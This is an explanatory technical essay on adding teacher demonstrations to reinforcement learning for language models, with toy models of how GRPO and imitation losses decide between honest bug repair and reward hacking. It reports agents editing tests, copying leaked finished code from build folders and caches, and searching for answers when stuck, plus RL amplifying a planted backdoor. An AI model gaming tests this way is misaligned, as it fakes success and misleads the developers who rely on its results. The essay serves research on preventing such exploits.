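# Adding teacher demonstrations to reinforcement learning to steer which strategies a model learns

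## How reinforcement learning picks a strategy, and where demonstrations can enter

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and raising the probability of whatever scored well. It is now a standard late stage of training for large language models, especially for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. RL needs only a way to score solutions, not examples of good ones, so a model can find ways to score well that nobody wanted. In another kind of training, a student model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are worked solutions from a teacher (a person or another model). Many developers use both methods, and the combination may raise scores. There has been much less research on whether it also changes how the student solves its tasks, and whether it can keep the student from cheating.

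### A bug, a test suite and two ways to pass

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a program. It receives the code and a description of the bug, and it can read files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, a script runs tests and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build such tasks in bulk. They search public code repositories for old bug reports with known fixes, restore the code to its state just before the fix, and keep the tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

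The model can find and fix the faulty line, or it can edit the tests until they pass on the broken program. If nothing in the set-up prevents it from editing the tests, both strategies earn a reward of 1.

The model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over what to write next given everything so far. A complete attempt sampled from it is a *rollout*, and the attempt's score is the *reward*. A *strategy* is a recognisable way of solving the task. Honest repair and test tampering are two strategies, and each covers a huge number of rollouts that differ in wording and detail. The test result is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true reward*, a correct repair, which the developer wants but cannot easily measure. Earning the proxy without doing the task as intended is *reward hacking*, or an exploit. Besides editing or deleting tests, Gui lists writing code that recognises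 the test inputs and making the program exit early with a success signal. Training reinforces all of these exactly as it would a real solution.

Researchers can expose the gap by building two graders. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a leaky grader supplied the reward for solving programming-contest problems, while a strict one served only for auditing. A submission that passes the leaky grader but fails the strict one is a candidate exploit.

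There is some evidence that sorting rollouts into strategies reflects differences in how training affects them, and is not only a convenience for human readers. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) calculated how much an update that strengthened one correct solution to a mathematics problem would also strengthen another. Solutions that used the same method strengthened each other substantially more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or even negative effects on each other. Another language model sorted the solutions by method, and the problems were mathematical, so it is an assumption that repair and tampering separate as cleanly in code.

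### Why training strengthens only what the policy samples

In a typical training step, the policy generates a group of rollouts, say eight, for one task. The script scores them, and the update makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. The updated policy then samples again. Rollouts from the current policy are *on-policy* data, while attempts from any other source, including demonstrations, are *off-policy*.

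A strategy that appears in none of the rollouts gets no score, so the update can't strengthen it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an idealised version in which the push on a behaviour equals its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so a behaviour with zero probability gets no push, however large its reward would have been.

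Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reached the same conclusion using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let *ω* be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then the covariance of *ω* and *s*. Traits that tend to accompany reward therefore spread, even if they don't affect the reward. If no output shows the trait, *s* is zero everywhere and so is the covariance. They tested the formula on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where they could calculate every quantity exactly, and it closely matched the observed changes.

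The rule is less strict in practice, for two reasons. First, language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, and training runs draw many samples. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a report on training software and office agents, used eight rollouts per task and 256 per update. If one rollout in a thousand tampered with the tests, fewer than 1% of the groups of eight would contain a case, but about 23% of the updates would, and over a hundred updates a case would be almost certain. Second, all rollouts come from the same parameters, so strengthening one attempt also changes the probability of similar attempts that the policy never sampled, the effect Huang and colleagues were measuring. The rule therefore holds better for broad strategies than for exact texts. For example, a policy that learns to edit tests in one repository may well try it in another.

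On a hard task, all eight rollouts may fail. Their rewards then all equal the group average and give no direction for learning. In one of the *Maco-RL* experiments, a separate, faster model screened 3,096 feature-building tasks and failed all eight attempts on 82.66% of them. By step 25 of training with uniform task sampling, the policy had produced a first success on 33 of these tasks, a little over 1%. A demonstration could supply a success on the rest straight away. An exploit can also do the most harm on hard tasks, because if the only rollout that passes is one that tampered, the update strengthens only tampering.

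### Exploits in present-day training

This is a practical problem in 2026. The *Maco-RL* team trained partly on CodeWorld, an environment where the agent must build a software feature across several files from written requirements and earns a reward only if all the required tests pass. In one early run, exploits appeared in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones.

Based on those two percentages, rollouts with an exploit earned a reward about 5.3 times as often as rollouts without one, which gave the policy an incentive to exploit. This ratio pools all tasks, so part of it may reflect which tasks happened to have a leak. More than two fifths of the successes the policy could learn from were exploits.

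In these exploits, the agents found finished code that the environment's builders had left in locations such as build folders and package caches, and copied it into place without tampering with the tests. The resulting program may work perfectly well, but the policy has practised searching for answers instead of writing software. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files, so the percentages apply only to one faulty set-up and don't show how often exploits occur in general.

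Agents also tamper with tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reviews a coding agent's rollouts in a hardened environment. Rollouts in which the agent tampered with the tests succeeded 47.29% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for all rollouts. The agent tried the exploit even though it had no visible advantage in that environment. One plausible reason is that agents cheat when they are stuck, which would also explain the lower success rate. Gui's results fit this explanation. Gui tested models on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in leaky RL environments. That may be right, but Gui examined finished models and could not observe how they had acquired it.

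### Five places where demonstrations can enter

**Before RL begins.** Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each word of a demonstration given the words before it. The standard recipe, SFT-then-RL, uses demonstrations only in this first stage. When the teacher is a model, SFT on its demonstrations is a form of distillation. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on these training methods, distinguishes the everyday sense of distillation, training on the teacher's outputs, from the technical sense, matching the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next word.

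For the bug example, SFT on good repairs makes honest repair more common in the first rollouts. RL then runs without the demonstrations, so they influence it only through what the policy now tends to sample. That influence can be large. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Yiming Zhang (2026) used SFT to plant a hidden behaviour that succeeded at most 0.2% of the time before RL. Ordinary RL raised that rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the behaviour earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Further RL can also undo the effect of a good starting point. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* includes a policy choosing between an honest method that works 80% of the time and a hack that always works. When the hack was rare at the outset, the policy learned the honest method first, but it still switched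 to the hack after enough further training.

**As an extra loss during RL.** The remaining options keep the teacher involved while RL is running. When demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts feed the same run, the name is mixed-policy training. The simplest version adds an imitation term to the objective:

total loss = RL loss + *λ* × SFT loss

The developer sets the weight *λ*. Each update now strengthens whatever passed the tests and also makes the teacher's repair somewhat more likely. The imitation term doesn't depend on the reward, so it keeps making the repair more likely even when tampering passes every test. However, it doesn't target tampering directly, and reduces its probability only by raising that of the repair.

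Demonstrations can enter as whole attempts among the rollouts. A group of eight might hold seven rollouts from the policy and one solution from the teacher, all scored by the same script. If the seven fail, the policy can still learn from the teacher's success. If two of the seven pass by tampering, they get the same reward of 1 as the teacher's repair, and the update strengthens both strategies. The algorithm also has to correct for the fact that the policy did not write the demonstration, commonly with an importance weight (the policy's probability of the text divided by the teacher's).

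**Prefix guidance** gives the policy the first part of a demonstration and has it write the rest. For example, the teacher's part might reproduce the bug and locate the faulty function, leaving the policy to write the correction and receive the reward. The policy can then write most of the rewarded text itself, and it may solve tasks it couldn't solve before. But it can still abandon the teacher's strategy partway through and turn to the test file.

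Huang and colleagues used a looser version of this. A coach model wrote several short openings for each mathematics problem. Each opening named a method, left out all calculations and answers, and started its own group of rollouts. The training loss excluded the coach's words. At test time, the policy had to propose its own method.

**A teacher can score the student's own attempts.** The student writes the whole rollout, and the teacher scores each word. In on-policy distillation, as Lambert describes it, the score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the word minus the logarithm of the student's. The score is positive when the teacher gives the word a higher probability than the student does, and negative when it gives a lower one.

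An older reason for working this way comes from imitation learning. A student trained only on the teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and in the worst case its total error can grow with the square of the attempt's length. If the teacher corrects the student in situations the student reaches itself, the error grows only in proportion to the length. Lambert cautions that this is more of an analogy when applied to language models.

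The teacher can also steer the student away from strategies such as editing the tests. When the student starts typing a command that does this, a teacher that would almost never do so assigns the command a very low probability, and the student gets a penalty at that point even if the tests later pass. This requires a teacher that does not tamper with tests itself. Lambert also notes that the teacher and student must split text into the same units. The teacher may also help produce better attempts. For Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, a judge looked through the RL rollouts for common mistakes and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then trained towards what it had written with the hint in view.

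### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the score rises, whether the strategy changes, and whether the exploit rate falls are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Most published comparisons address only the first.

Imagine that, without demonstrations, the policy passes the tests in 40 of 100 attempts, 30 by honest repair and 10 by tampering. Adding demonstrations could lead to any of the following (the numbers are invented):

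| Outcome | Tests passed | Honest repairs | Tampering | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40 | 30 | 10 | – |
| A | 60 | 45 | 15 | Higher score, more exploits |
| B | 35 | 35 | 0 | Lower score, no exploits |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10 | Repairs now follow the teacher's method; score and exploits as before |

A benchmark score would rank A first and B last, and would miss C. A developer who cares about cheating might well prefer B, which also has more honest repairs than the run without demonstrations.

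A test set is enough to measure the score, but detecting a change of strategy requires classifying the attempts or designing a probe. Soubki and colleagues designed a probe for an experiment on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. To find out whether the model was relying on the suggestion, they asked each question twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and compared how often the model chose the first wrong suggestion in the two cases.

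Measuring an exploit rate requires a clear denominator and a check that the exploit cannot fool, such as the strict grader in the contest experiment. *Maco-RL* gives two figures for the same behaviour in the same run. The policy exploited the environment 12.33% of the time, and 42.84% of its rewarded experience came from doing so. The exploit must also still be available when researchers measure the rate. A policy that never edits a locked test file may have learned to repair bugs, or only that the file is locked.

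## What the update rule says about competing strategies

GRPO strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to its *advantage*. In the simplest version, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group. The original algorithm also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removed this division and a division by answer length because both biased training, and named the result Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) isolates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which is to rescale the whole update for a task. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of attempts within a group, so the simple version is enough for comparing strategies.

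### One demonstration among seven rollouts

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with groups of eight attempts, made up of seven rollouts from the policy and one solution from a stronger model. They left out the division by the standard deviation and kept only demonstrations that an automatic answer checker had accepted.

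Suppose a developer uses the same set-up for the bug-fixing task. The teacher's honest repair passes the tests, and any rollout that passes does so by tampering. The advantages are then:

| Rollouts that tamper and pass | Group average | Demonstration | Each exploit | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.875 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
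| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all the rollouts fail, the demonstration gets a large positive advantage and the update favours repair. If the group contains three exploits, each gets the same +0.5 advantage as the demonstration, so tampering has a combined advantage of 1.5 against 0.5 for repair. The demonstration raises the group average, but this only lowers each exploit's advantage from 0.57 to 0.5. If all seven rollouts tamper, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task, even though the group contains a correct repair.

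Yan and colleagues intended the demonstration to have the most influence when the policy fails, and less once the policy succeeds by itself. This works well if the grader is sound. If the grader rewards an exploit, the demonstration loses influence in the same way once the policy succeeds by using that exploit.

Dividing by the standard deviation would not help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a group split seven to one has a small standard deviation, so the division inflates its advantages. The lone demonstration in the first row would get about +2.65, compared with +1 for a success in an evenly split group. That puts more emphasis on tasks that only the teacher can solve, but a demonstration and an exploit in the same group still get identical advantages. (All these figures come before any correction for off-policy data, which can change how much the demonstration counts.)

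The reward alone therefore never favours an honest solution over an exploit that scores the same. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a broader version for graders that accept every correct answer and also some wrong ones. With these graders, expected reward depends only on the total probability of accepted answers, not on how that total is split between correct answers and exploits. The paper also proves that the complete training record, including every answer, score and gradient, is not enough to tell whether any accepted answers are exploits. No method that uses only this record is guaranteed to reduce exploits without also reducing correct answers.

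Information about correctness has to come from somewhere else. A demonstration can provide it if the developer has good reason to trust the teacher, but the teacher passing the same leaky tests is not a good reason. Moya and colleagues instead used audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was correct. Unlike a demonstration, which only marks one solution as good, an audit can mark an exploit as bad.

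### Two strategies and an imitation loss

The extra imitation loss doesn't depend on the reward. A toy model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose the policy has two strategies for a task. With probability *p* it attempts an honest repair, which passes the tests at a rate *q*. Otherwise it tampers, which always passes. An imitation loss of weight *w* pulls it towards the teacher's honest repair. Training then maximises

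*pq* + (1 − *p*) + *w* log *p*

The first two terms are the average reward. The last is the part of the imitation loss that depends on the choice of strategy, with its sign reversed because this is something to maximise. The slope of the whole expression with respect to *p* is *q* − 1 + *w*/*p*, which is zero at

*p* = *w* / (1 − *q*)

Since *p* can't exceed 1, the honest strategy takes over completely once *w* reaches 1 − *q*.

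With *q* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.1, *p* settles at 0.25. Out of 100 attempts, 75 tamper, 15 repair the bug, and 10 try honestly to repair it but fail. The developer needs *w* to be at least 0.4 to eliminate the tampering. The pass rate then drops from 90% to 60%, so the run looks worse to anyone who watches only the tests.

| Honest success rate *q* | Honest share *p* at *w* = 0.1 | Tests passed at *w* = 0.1 | Weight needed for honesty to take over |
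|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 90% | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 90% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 0.1 |

The third column is constant because the pass rate at the optimum is 1 − *w* whenever the exploit survives. So four policies with the same score can range from mostly tampering to entirely honest.

Harder tasks need a stronger imitation loss, and they are also the tasks where the policy gains most from exploits. However, this analysis treats *q*, the honest strategy's success rate, as fixed, but good demonstrations should raise it. If they raised *q* from 0.6 to 0.9, an imitation weight of 0.1 would be enough. Demonstrations might therefore reduce exploits both by pulling the policy towards the honest strategy and by making that strategy succeed more often. The second seems preferable because it doesn't reduce reward.

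The imitation term also remains effective when the honest strategy is rare. It adds *w*/*p* to the slope, which grows as *p* falls, so any positive weight keeps the honest strategy from disappearing. By contrast, a demonstration's advantage within the group shrinks towards zero as exploits take over. *SRFT* (2025) uses both methods in one training stage, applying an imitation loss to the demonstrations and also including them in the rollout groups. In the model, only the imitation loss would still favour the honest strategy once nearly every rollout tampered.

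Developers often anchor the policy in another way, by penalizing its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point. A policy that starts out honest, thanks to earlier demonstrations, may not stay honest under this penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under the penalty, in which each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/*β*), where *β* is the penalty's weight. If each strategy counts as a single output with its average reward, a policy that starts at 50% honest with *q* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1 ends at about 2% honest. An imitation loss of the same weight holds it at 25%. Huang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. When the gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to the penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly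 all its probability on the best one.

This does not mean that a developer can simply increase *w*. Real demonstrations also affect wording, length and layout, which the model does not include. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared three recipes on mathematics problems for grades 3 to 5. The worst was a plain sum of the RL and imitation losses with a fixed weight of 1, which did much worse than RL without demonstrations. The comparison measured reward, not strategy, so it shows that crude mixing can reduce reward but does not settle what happens to exploits.

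### What happens when the demonstrations stop

In SFT-then-RL, the RL stage has no imitation loss, so *w* = 0. With *q* = 0.6, the slope is −0.4 at every value of *p*. The policy eventually converges to the exploit from any starting point except one where it never tampers. The demonstrations affect how long this takes, but not the end result. The washing-out prediction is that enough RL will erase a preference that came from earlier demonstrations if an exploit gets more reward than the honest strategy and the policy sometimes finds the exploit.

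The closest published analysis is *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), which studies GRPO with an unreliable grader. It defines *J* as the rate at which the grader rewards good solutions minus the rate at which it rewards bad ones. Bad solutions die out when *J* is positive and take over when it is negative. At *J* = 0, training has no systematic direction. An honest strategy with success rate *q* competing against an exploit that always passes corresponds to *J* = *q* − 1, which is negative for any *q* below 1.

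Rad and colleagues tested the boundary by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and corrupting the test results at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. However, the errors were synthetic noise rather than a loophole the policy could find. A real exploit may also be available on only some tasks.

Under this prediction, demonstrations could still help a lot in a run of ordinary length. In the equation Rad and colleagues derived, without the standard-deviation term, *p* changes at a speed proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]², so a rare strategy grows very slowly at first. Compared with an exploit that starts at 10%, one that starts at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50%, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long. A developer who used demonstrations to make tampering very rare might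 therefore finish training before it spread, but a longer run or a higher learning rate could bring it back.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* contains a clean example of washing-out in a language model, although it doesn't involve an exploit. The researchers used SFT to teach a small model two strategies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After SFT on 1,500 transcripts, the model used each strategy about half the time. RL on questions labelled A then reduced Bob's share to zero. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, even though the questions were the same apart from the label.

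Half of the demonstrations had taught Bob's strategy, and RL still removed it. This case is extreme because Bob refused every question in the RL stage and so earned no reward. An honest strategy that passes 60% of the time would decline much more slowly. But the paper's matching theorem also covers small gaps in reward. If RL can only change how often the policy uses each of several fixed strategies, the frequency of every strategy with less than the highest average reward eventually falls to zero.

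*Beyond Two-Stage Training* reports a similar pattern in its reward curves, with SFT helping most early in RL and less later. The paper attributes this decline to the policy returning to unguided exploration without the supervised signal. But the advantage of a head start can also shrink because the other runs catch up, and reward curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When both strategies always pass

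When *q* = 1, however, the honest strategy passes every time, just like the exploit, so the average reward is 1 whatever the value of *p*. Any positive *w* moves the policy all the way to the honest strategy. When the developer then removes the imitation loss, every advantage is zero, so the policy stays there. In this case, demonstrations before RL could have a lasting effect.

A policy that still fails sometimes does not stand still, even if correct repairs and exploits get equal rewards. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

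*p*₁*a*₁ − *p*₂*a*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the advantages. With equal advantages, the more common outcome pulls ahead. The policy samples it more often, so it gets more of the updates, and it then becomes more common still.

For example, suppose 30% of attempts are correct repairs, 10% are successful exploits and 60% fail. Both kinds of success have an advantage of 0.6, so the ratio of repairs to exploits starts to grow at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the policy treats the three outcomes as independent options, then by the time failures have fallen to 5%, about 87% of attempts are repairs and 8% are exploits, so the ratio has grown from 3:1 to about 11:1. If exploits had started at 30% and repairs at 10%, exploits would have gained the same lead.

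Demonstrations before RL could therefore matter a great deal, because they can determine which strategy is more common when RL starts. A KL penalty would change the outcome, because the best policy under it keeps the starting ratio between equally rewarded outputs. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, which stops the more common outcome from pulling ahead. This would protect a rare strategy whether it is honest or an exploit.

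Exact ties are probably uncommon in practice, and a real network does not treat its options as independent. Moya and colleagues found that correct answers could lose an early lead in an artificial decision problem where correct answers and exploits earned the same reward. When exploits made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness improved along with reward. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, although correct answers had started well ahead. They attribute this to the answers sharing parameters, so that an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can favour exploits even more.

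The same happened when Moya and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters on a digit-replacement task. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so the model could exploit the grader by copying the hint. The SFT data was 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

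The two strategies may not have been tied, although the result looks like a tie that happened to resolve in favor of the exploit. A correct answer and a copied hint earn the same reward, but an honest attempt can get the last two digits wrong, while copying the hint always gets them right. Measured by strategy, *q* would then have been below 1, giving the exploit the advantage from the start. The same would apply to most programming tasks, where tampering is more reliable than repair.

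### What hybrid RL theory guarantees

A separate line of theory covers *hybrid RL*, in which an agent learns from both existing data and its own actions. The existing, or *offline*, data consist of recorded situations, actions, rewards and next situations, and can include demonstrations. The theory concerns how much faster the agent learns with both sources and whether it can reach a high reward with a reasonable amount of experience.

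*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analysed an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. In each round, the agent takes the actions it currently estimates to be best, adds the results to its data, and fits new estimates to the offline and new data together. It never has to take actions just to explore. If its estimates are accurate in the situations it now reaches, it performs at least about as well as any policy the offline data cover, and if they are inaccurate, the new data correct them.

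The proof needs four assumptions:

- The offline data *cover* a good policy, meaning that estimates which are accurate on the data are also accurate where that policy goes. The data may contain plenty of bad behaviour too.
- The environment has low *bilinear rank*, a technical condition under which a small number of dimensions, *d*, captures how the agent's estimation errors vary from policy to policy.
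- The family of functions that the algorithm uses for its estimates is *Bellman complete*. If the algorithm takes any function in the family and computes the immediate reward plus the best estimated reward from the next step, the result is in the family too.
- A computer can solve the least-squares fitting problem at each round.

If the data cover the best policy, then the number of samples needed to come within *ε* of its reward grows roughly as

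*C*² *V*² *H*³ *d* / *ε*²

where *C* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy, *V* is the largest possible total reward and *H* is the number of steps in an attempt. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling *C* quadruples the data required, and so does halving the permitted shortfall. Song and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient algorithm that works under these assumptions with only offline data or only new experience.

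Their analysis also gives a reason to keep using demonstrations during RL. The offline data must retain a substantial weight in every round. If the agent uses the demonstrations only as a warm start, new experience gradually crowds them out, and the agent may forget what they contained. It can lose even a high-reward strategy this way, because it no longer trains on it. In the two-strategy model, by contrast, the honest strategy washes out because the exploit gets more reward.

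Song and colleagues cite an earlier finding that offline data bring no statistical improvement in environments small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every situation. That finding concerned the worst case, and *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) proved that hybrid RL can still need fewer samples in such environments. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) describes an analysis in which good coverage and a limited amount of new experience reduce the leading term in the number of samples needed from 1/*ε*² to 1/*ε*^(8/5). For a shortfall *ε* of 0.01, that is about one-sixth as many samples, ignoring constants.

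All these guarantees concern the proxy reward that the agent is trained on. In the bug-fixing example, honest demonstrations cover a policy that passes 60% of the time. Under the theorem, the trained agent will do about as well as that policy or better. This sets only a minimum score, so an agent that always tampers, and passes 100% of the time, also meets the guarantee. If the offline data also contain tampering, they cover the policy with the highest proxy reward, and the theorem implies that the agent can efficiently learn to tamper.

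Honest data might still help in a way the theorem doesn't capture, because an agent that already has a good strategy explores less and may never come across the exploit. That is plausible for exploits that are hard to find, but a policy that tampers in one rollout out of a hundred has already found one.

The theory also doesn't apply directly to language models. Song and colleagues studied an algorithm that estimates values, while GRPO adjusts the probabilities of whole attempts, and a large language model is unlikely to satisfy the four assumptions exactly. The idea of coverage still applies. *ExpRL* (2026) argues that the success of RL on a language model depends critically on which reasoning skills the base model already covers, and that imitation may be a limited way of broadening them. It instead uses teacher solutions to score the policy's own attempts, giving partial credit for progress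 towards the reference solution.

*ExpRL* uses demonstrations to change the reward itself, although it was not designed to prevent exploits. In the two-strategy model, suppose that comparison with the teacher's repair cut the reward for tampering from 1 to 0.5 and left the reward for the honest strategy at 0.6. The honest strategy would then have the higher reward, so training would keep making it more likely, even without an imitation loss.

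## The importance-weighting problem

The advantages calculated so far treat a demonstration as if the policy had written it. The importance weight, which is the policy's probability of producing a text divided by the author's, is meant to correct for this, but it stops working for long texts. The substitute developers choose strongly affects how much of a teacher's strategy the policy can learn.

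### What the weight corrects

Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity *f* over the texts *y* that the policy *π* would write, but only has texts from a teacher *μ*. The two averages are related by

Σ *π*(*y*) *f*(*y*) = Σ *μ*(*y*) × [*π*(*y*)/*μ*(*y*)] × *f*(*y*)

So the developer can average over the teacher's texts, weighting each by *π*(*y*)/*μ*(*y*). A text that the policy would write half as often as the teacher counts half as much. The result is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the teacher could have written anything the policy might write.

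In RL, *f* is the change that a text makes to the policy's parameters, so correctly weighted demonstrations produce, on average, the same update as the policy's own rollouts. If the policy uses the teacher's strategy once in 10,000 attempts, its own rollouts would strengthen that strategy very slowly, and correctly weighted demonstrations would be just as slow on average. The demonstrations still help because they reliably supply a success that the policy would rarely produce by chance. But a developer who wants the policy to adopt the strategy faster has to depart from the correct weight, which biases the update. The methods below differ mainly in which bias they introduce.

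The correct weight is also unusable in practice. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a whole text is the product of one ratio per token. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 0.99 at every token gives a weight of about 0.00004, while a ratio of 1.01 gives about 21,000. The average weight over everything the teacher might write is 1, so when most weights are close to zero, a few must be enormous, and a training batch will usually contain none of them.

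RL algorithms for language models therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When All Rollouts Fail* that this ratio corrects for the choice of the next token given the text so far, but not for how likely the policy was to reach that text. Suppose a demonstration opens with a step that the policy takes once in 1,000 attempts. Per-token weighting shrinks the update for that step, but weights the hundreds of tokens after it as though the policy regularly got that far. This biases the update, though possibly in a useful way, because the policy learns how to continue from a point it rarely reaches.

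### Unknown probabilities, different tokens and clipping

Even the per-token ratio is often unavailable. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, note that the probabilities behind expert demonstrations are often unknown. A public dataset may contain only text, and a human author has no token probabilities. A teacher model that the developer can run may still split text into tokens differently from the student. One model might treat a word as a single token where the other uses three, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

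Clipping causes a different problem. In ordinary GRPO, the denominator of the ratio is the policy's own probability when it wrote the rollout, so every ratio starts at 1. The algorithm typically stops strengthening a token once its ratio passes about 1.2, which prevents any batch from moving the policy too far. When the denominator is the teacher's probability instead, the ratio can start far from 1. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the policy gives it 0.5, the ratio starts at 50, and clipping removes the token's contribution from the start. Wang and colleagues cite several reports that this kind of mismatch can destabilise training, including the paper on PrefixRL, a form of prefix guidance.

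### LUFFY sets the teacher's probability to 1

Yan and colleagues put one teacher solution in each group of eight attempts. Their method, LUFFY, sets the teacher's probability of every token to 1, so the weight of each demonstration token is *p*, the policy's own probability of it. This lets the developer use ready-made solutions from any model, whatever its tokenizer. LUFFY also drops clipping for the demonstrations, though their weights would not have reached the upper limit because they never exceed 1.

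Setting the teacher's probability for each token to 1 assumes that the teacher always writes exactly this solution. The correction is unbiased only if the teacher could have written anything the policy might write, and a teacher with only one possible solution does not meet that condition. The assumption also distorts the weights wherever the real teacher was unsure. If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the policy gives it 0.01, the correct ratio is 0.5, but the assumption makes it 0.01.

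For a token with advantage *A*, the objective is *p* × *A*, and its gradient is

*p* × *A* × ∇log *p*

A plain imitation loss uses ∇log *p* alone. With the extra factor *p*, a token the policy would almost never write barely affects the update, however important it was to the teacher's solution.

Yan and colleagues found that this problem made the policy's entropy fall much faster than in RL without demonstrations. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training was reinforcing the parts of the teacher's text to which the policy already gave high probability, and the policy was becoming nearly deterministic. The policy's scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off and ended close to those of RL without demonstrations.

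Their remedy, *policy shaping*, replaces the weight *p* with

*f*(*p*) = *p* / (*p* + 0.1)

The factor in front of *A* × ∇log *p* is then *p* × *f*′(*p*), which equals 0.1*p* / (*p* + 0.1)².

| Policy's probability of the teacher's token | Factor in a plain imitation loss | Factor before shaping | Factor after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
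| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Before shaping, the factor for a token with probability 0.9 is 90 times that for a token with probability 0.01, but shaping makes the two almost equal. The shaped factor peaks at *p* = 0.1, the constant in the formula, so the constant determines how unfamiliar a token should be to get the most weight. Of the five values tried for the constant between 0.05 and 0.5, 0.1 gave the best scores, with notable declines on either side.

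Even with shaping, the factor stays small for very rare tokens. When *p* is small, the factor is close to 10*p*, which is ten times larger than before but still proportional to the policy's own probability.

An ablation that added the parts of LUFFY one at a time suggests that the weighting matters a good deal. RL without demonstrations averaged 45.5 across six mathematics benchmarks. Adding demonstrations without shaping lowered the average to 44.4, and adding shaping raised it to 47.8. LUFFY's final score of 50.1 also required removing clipping from the policy's own rollouts. Shaping lowered the score to 42.0 when applied to RL without demonstrations, so its benefit seems to come from what the policy learns from the teacher's text.

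### What the convergence theorem covers

Yan and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. It assumes that the objective is smooth, that no gradient exceeds a size *σ*, and that clipping keeps every weight between a lower limit *w*₁ and an upper limit *w*₂. With a suitable step size, the smallest expected squared gradient over *K* steps is then at most a constant times

*σ* × √(*w*₂ / (*K* *w*₁))

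Quadrupling the number of steps halves this bound, so at some point in a long run the objective is nearly flat around the policy. That policy may still be a bad one. For example, the objective is also flat around a policy that always tampers with the tests, because every advantage is then zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show which strategy the policy will end up with.

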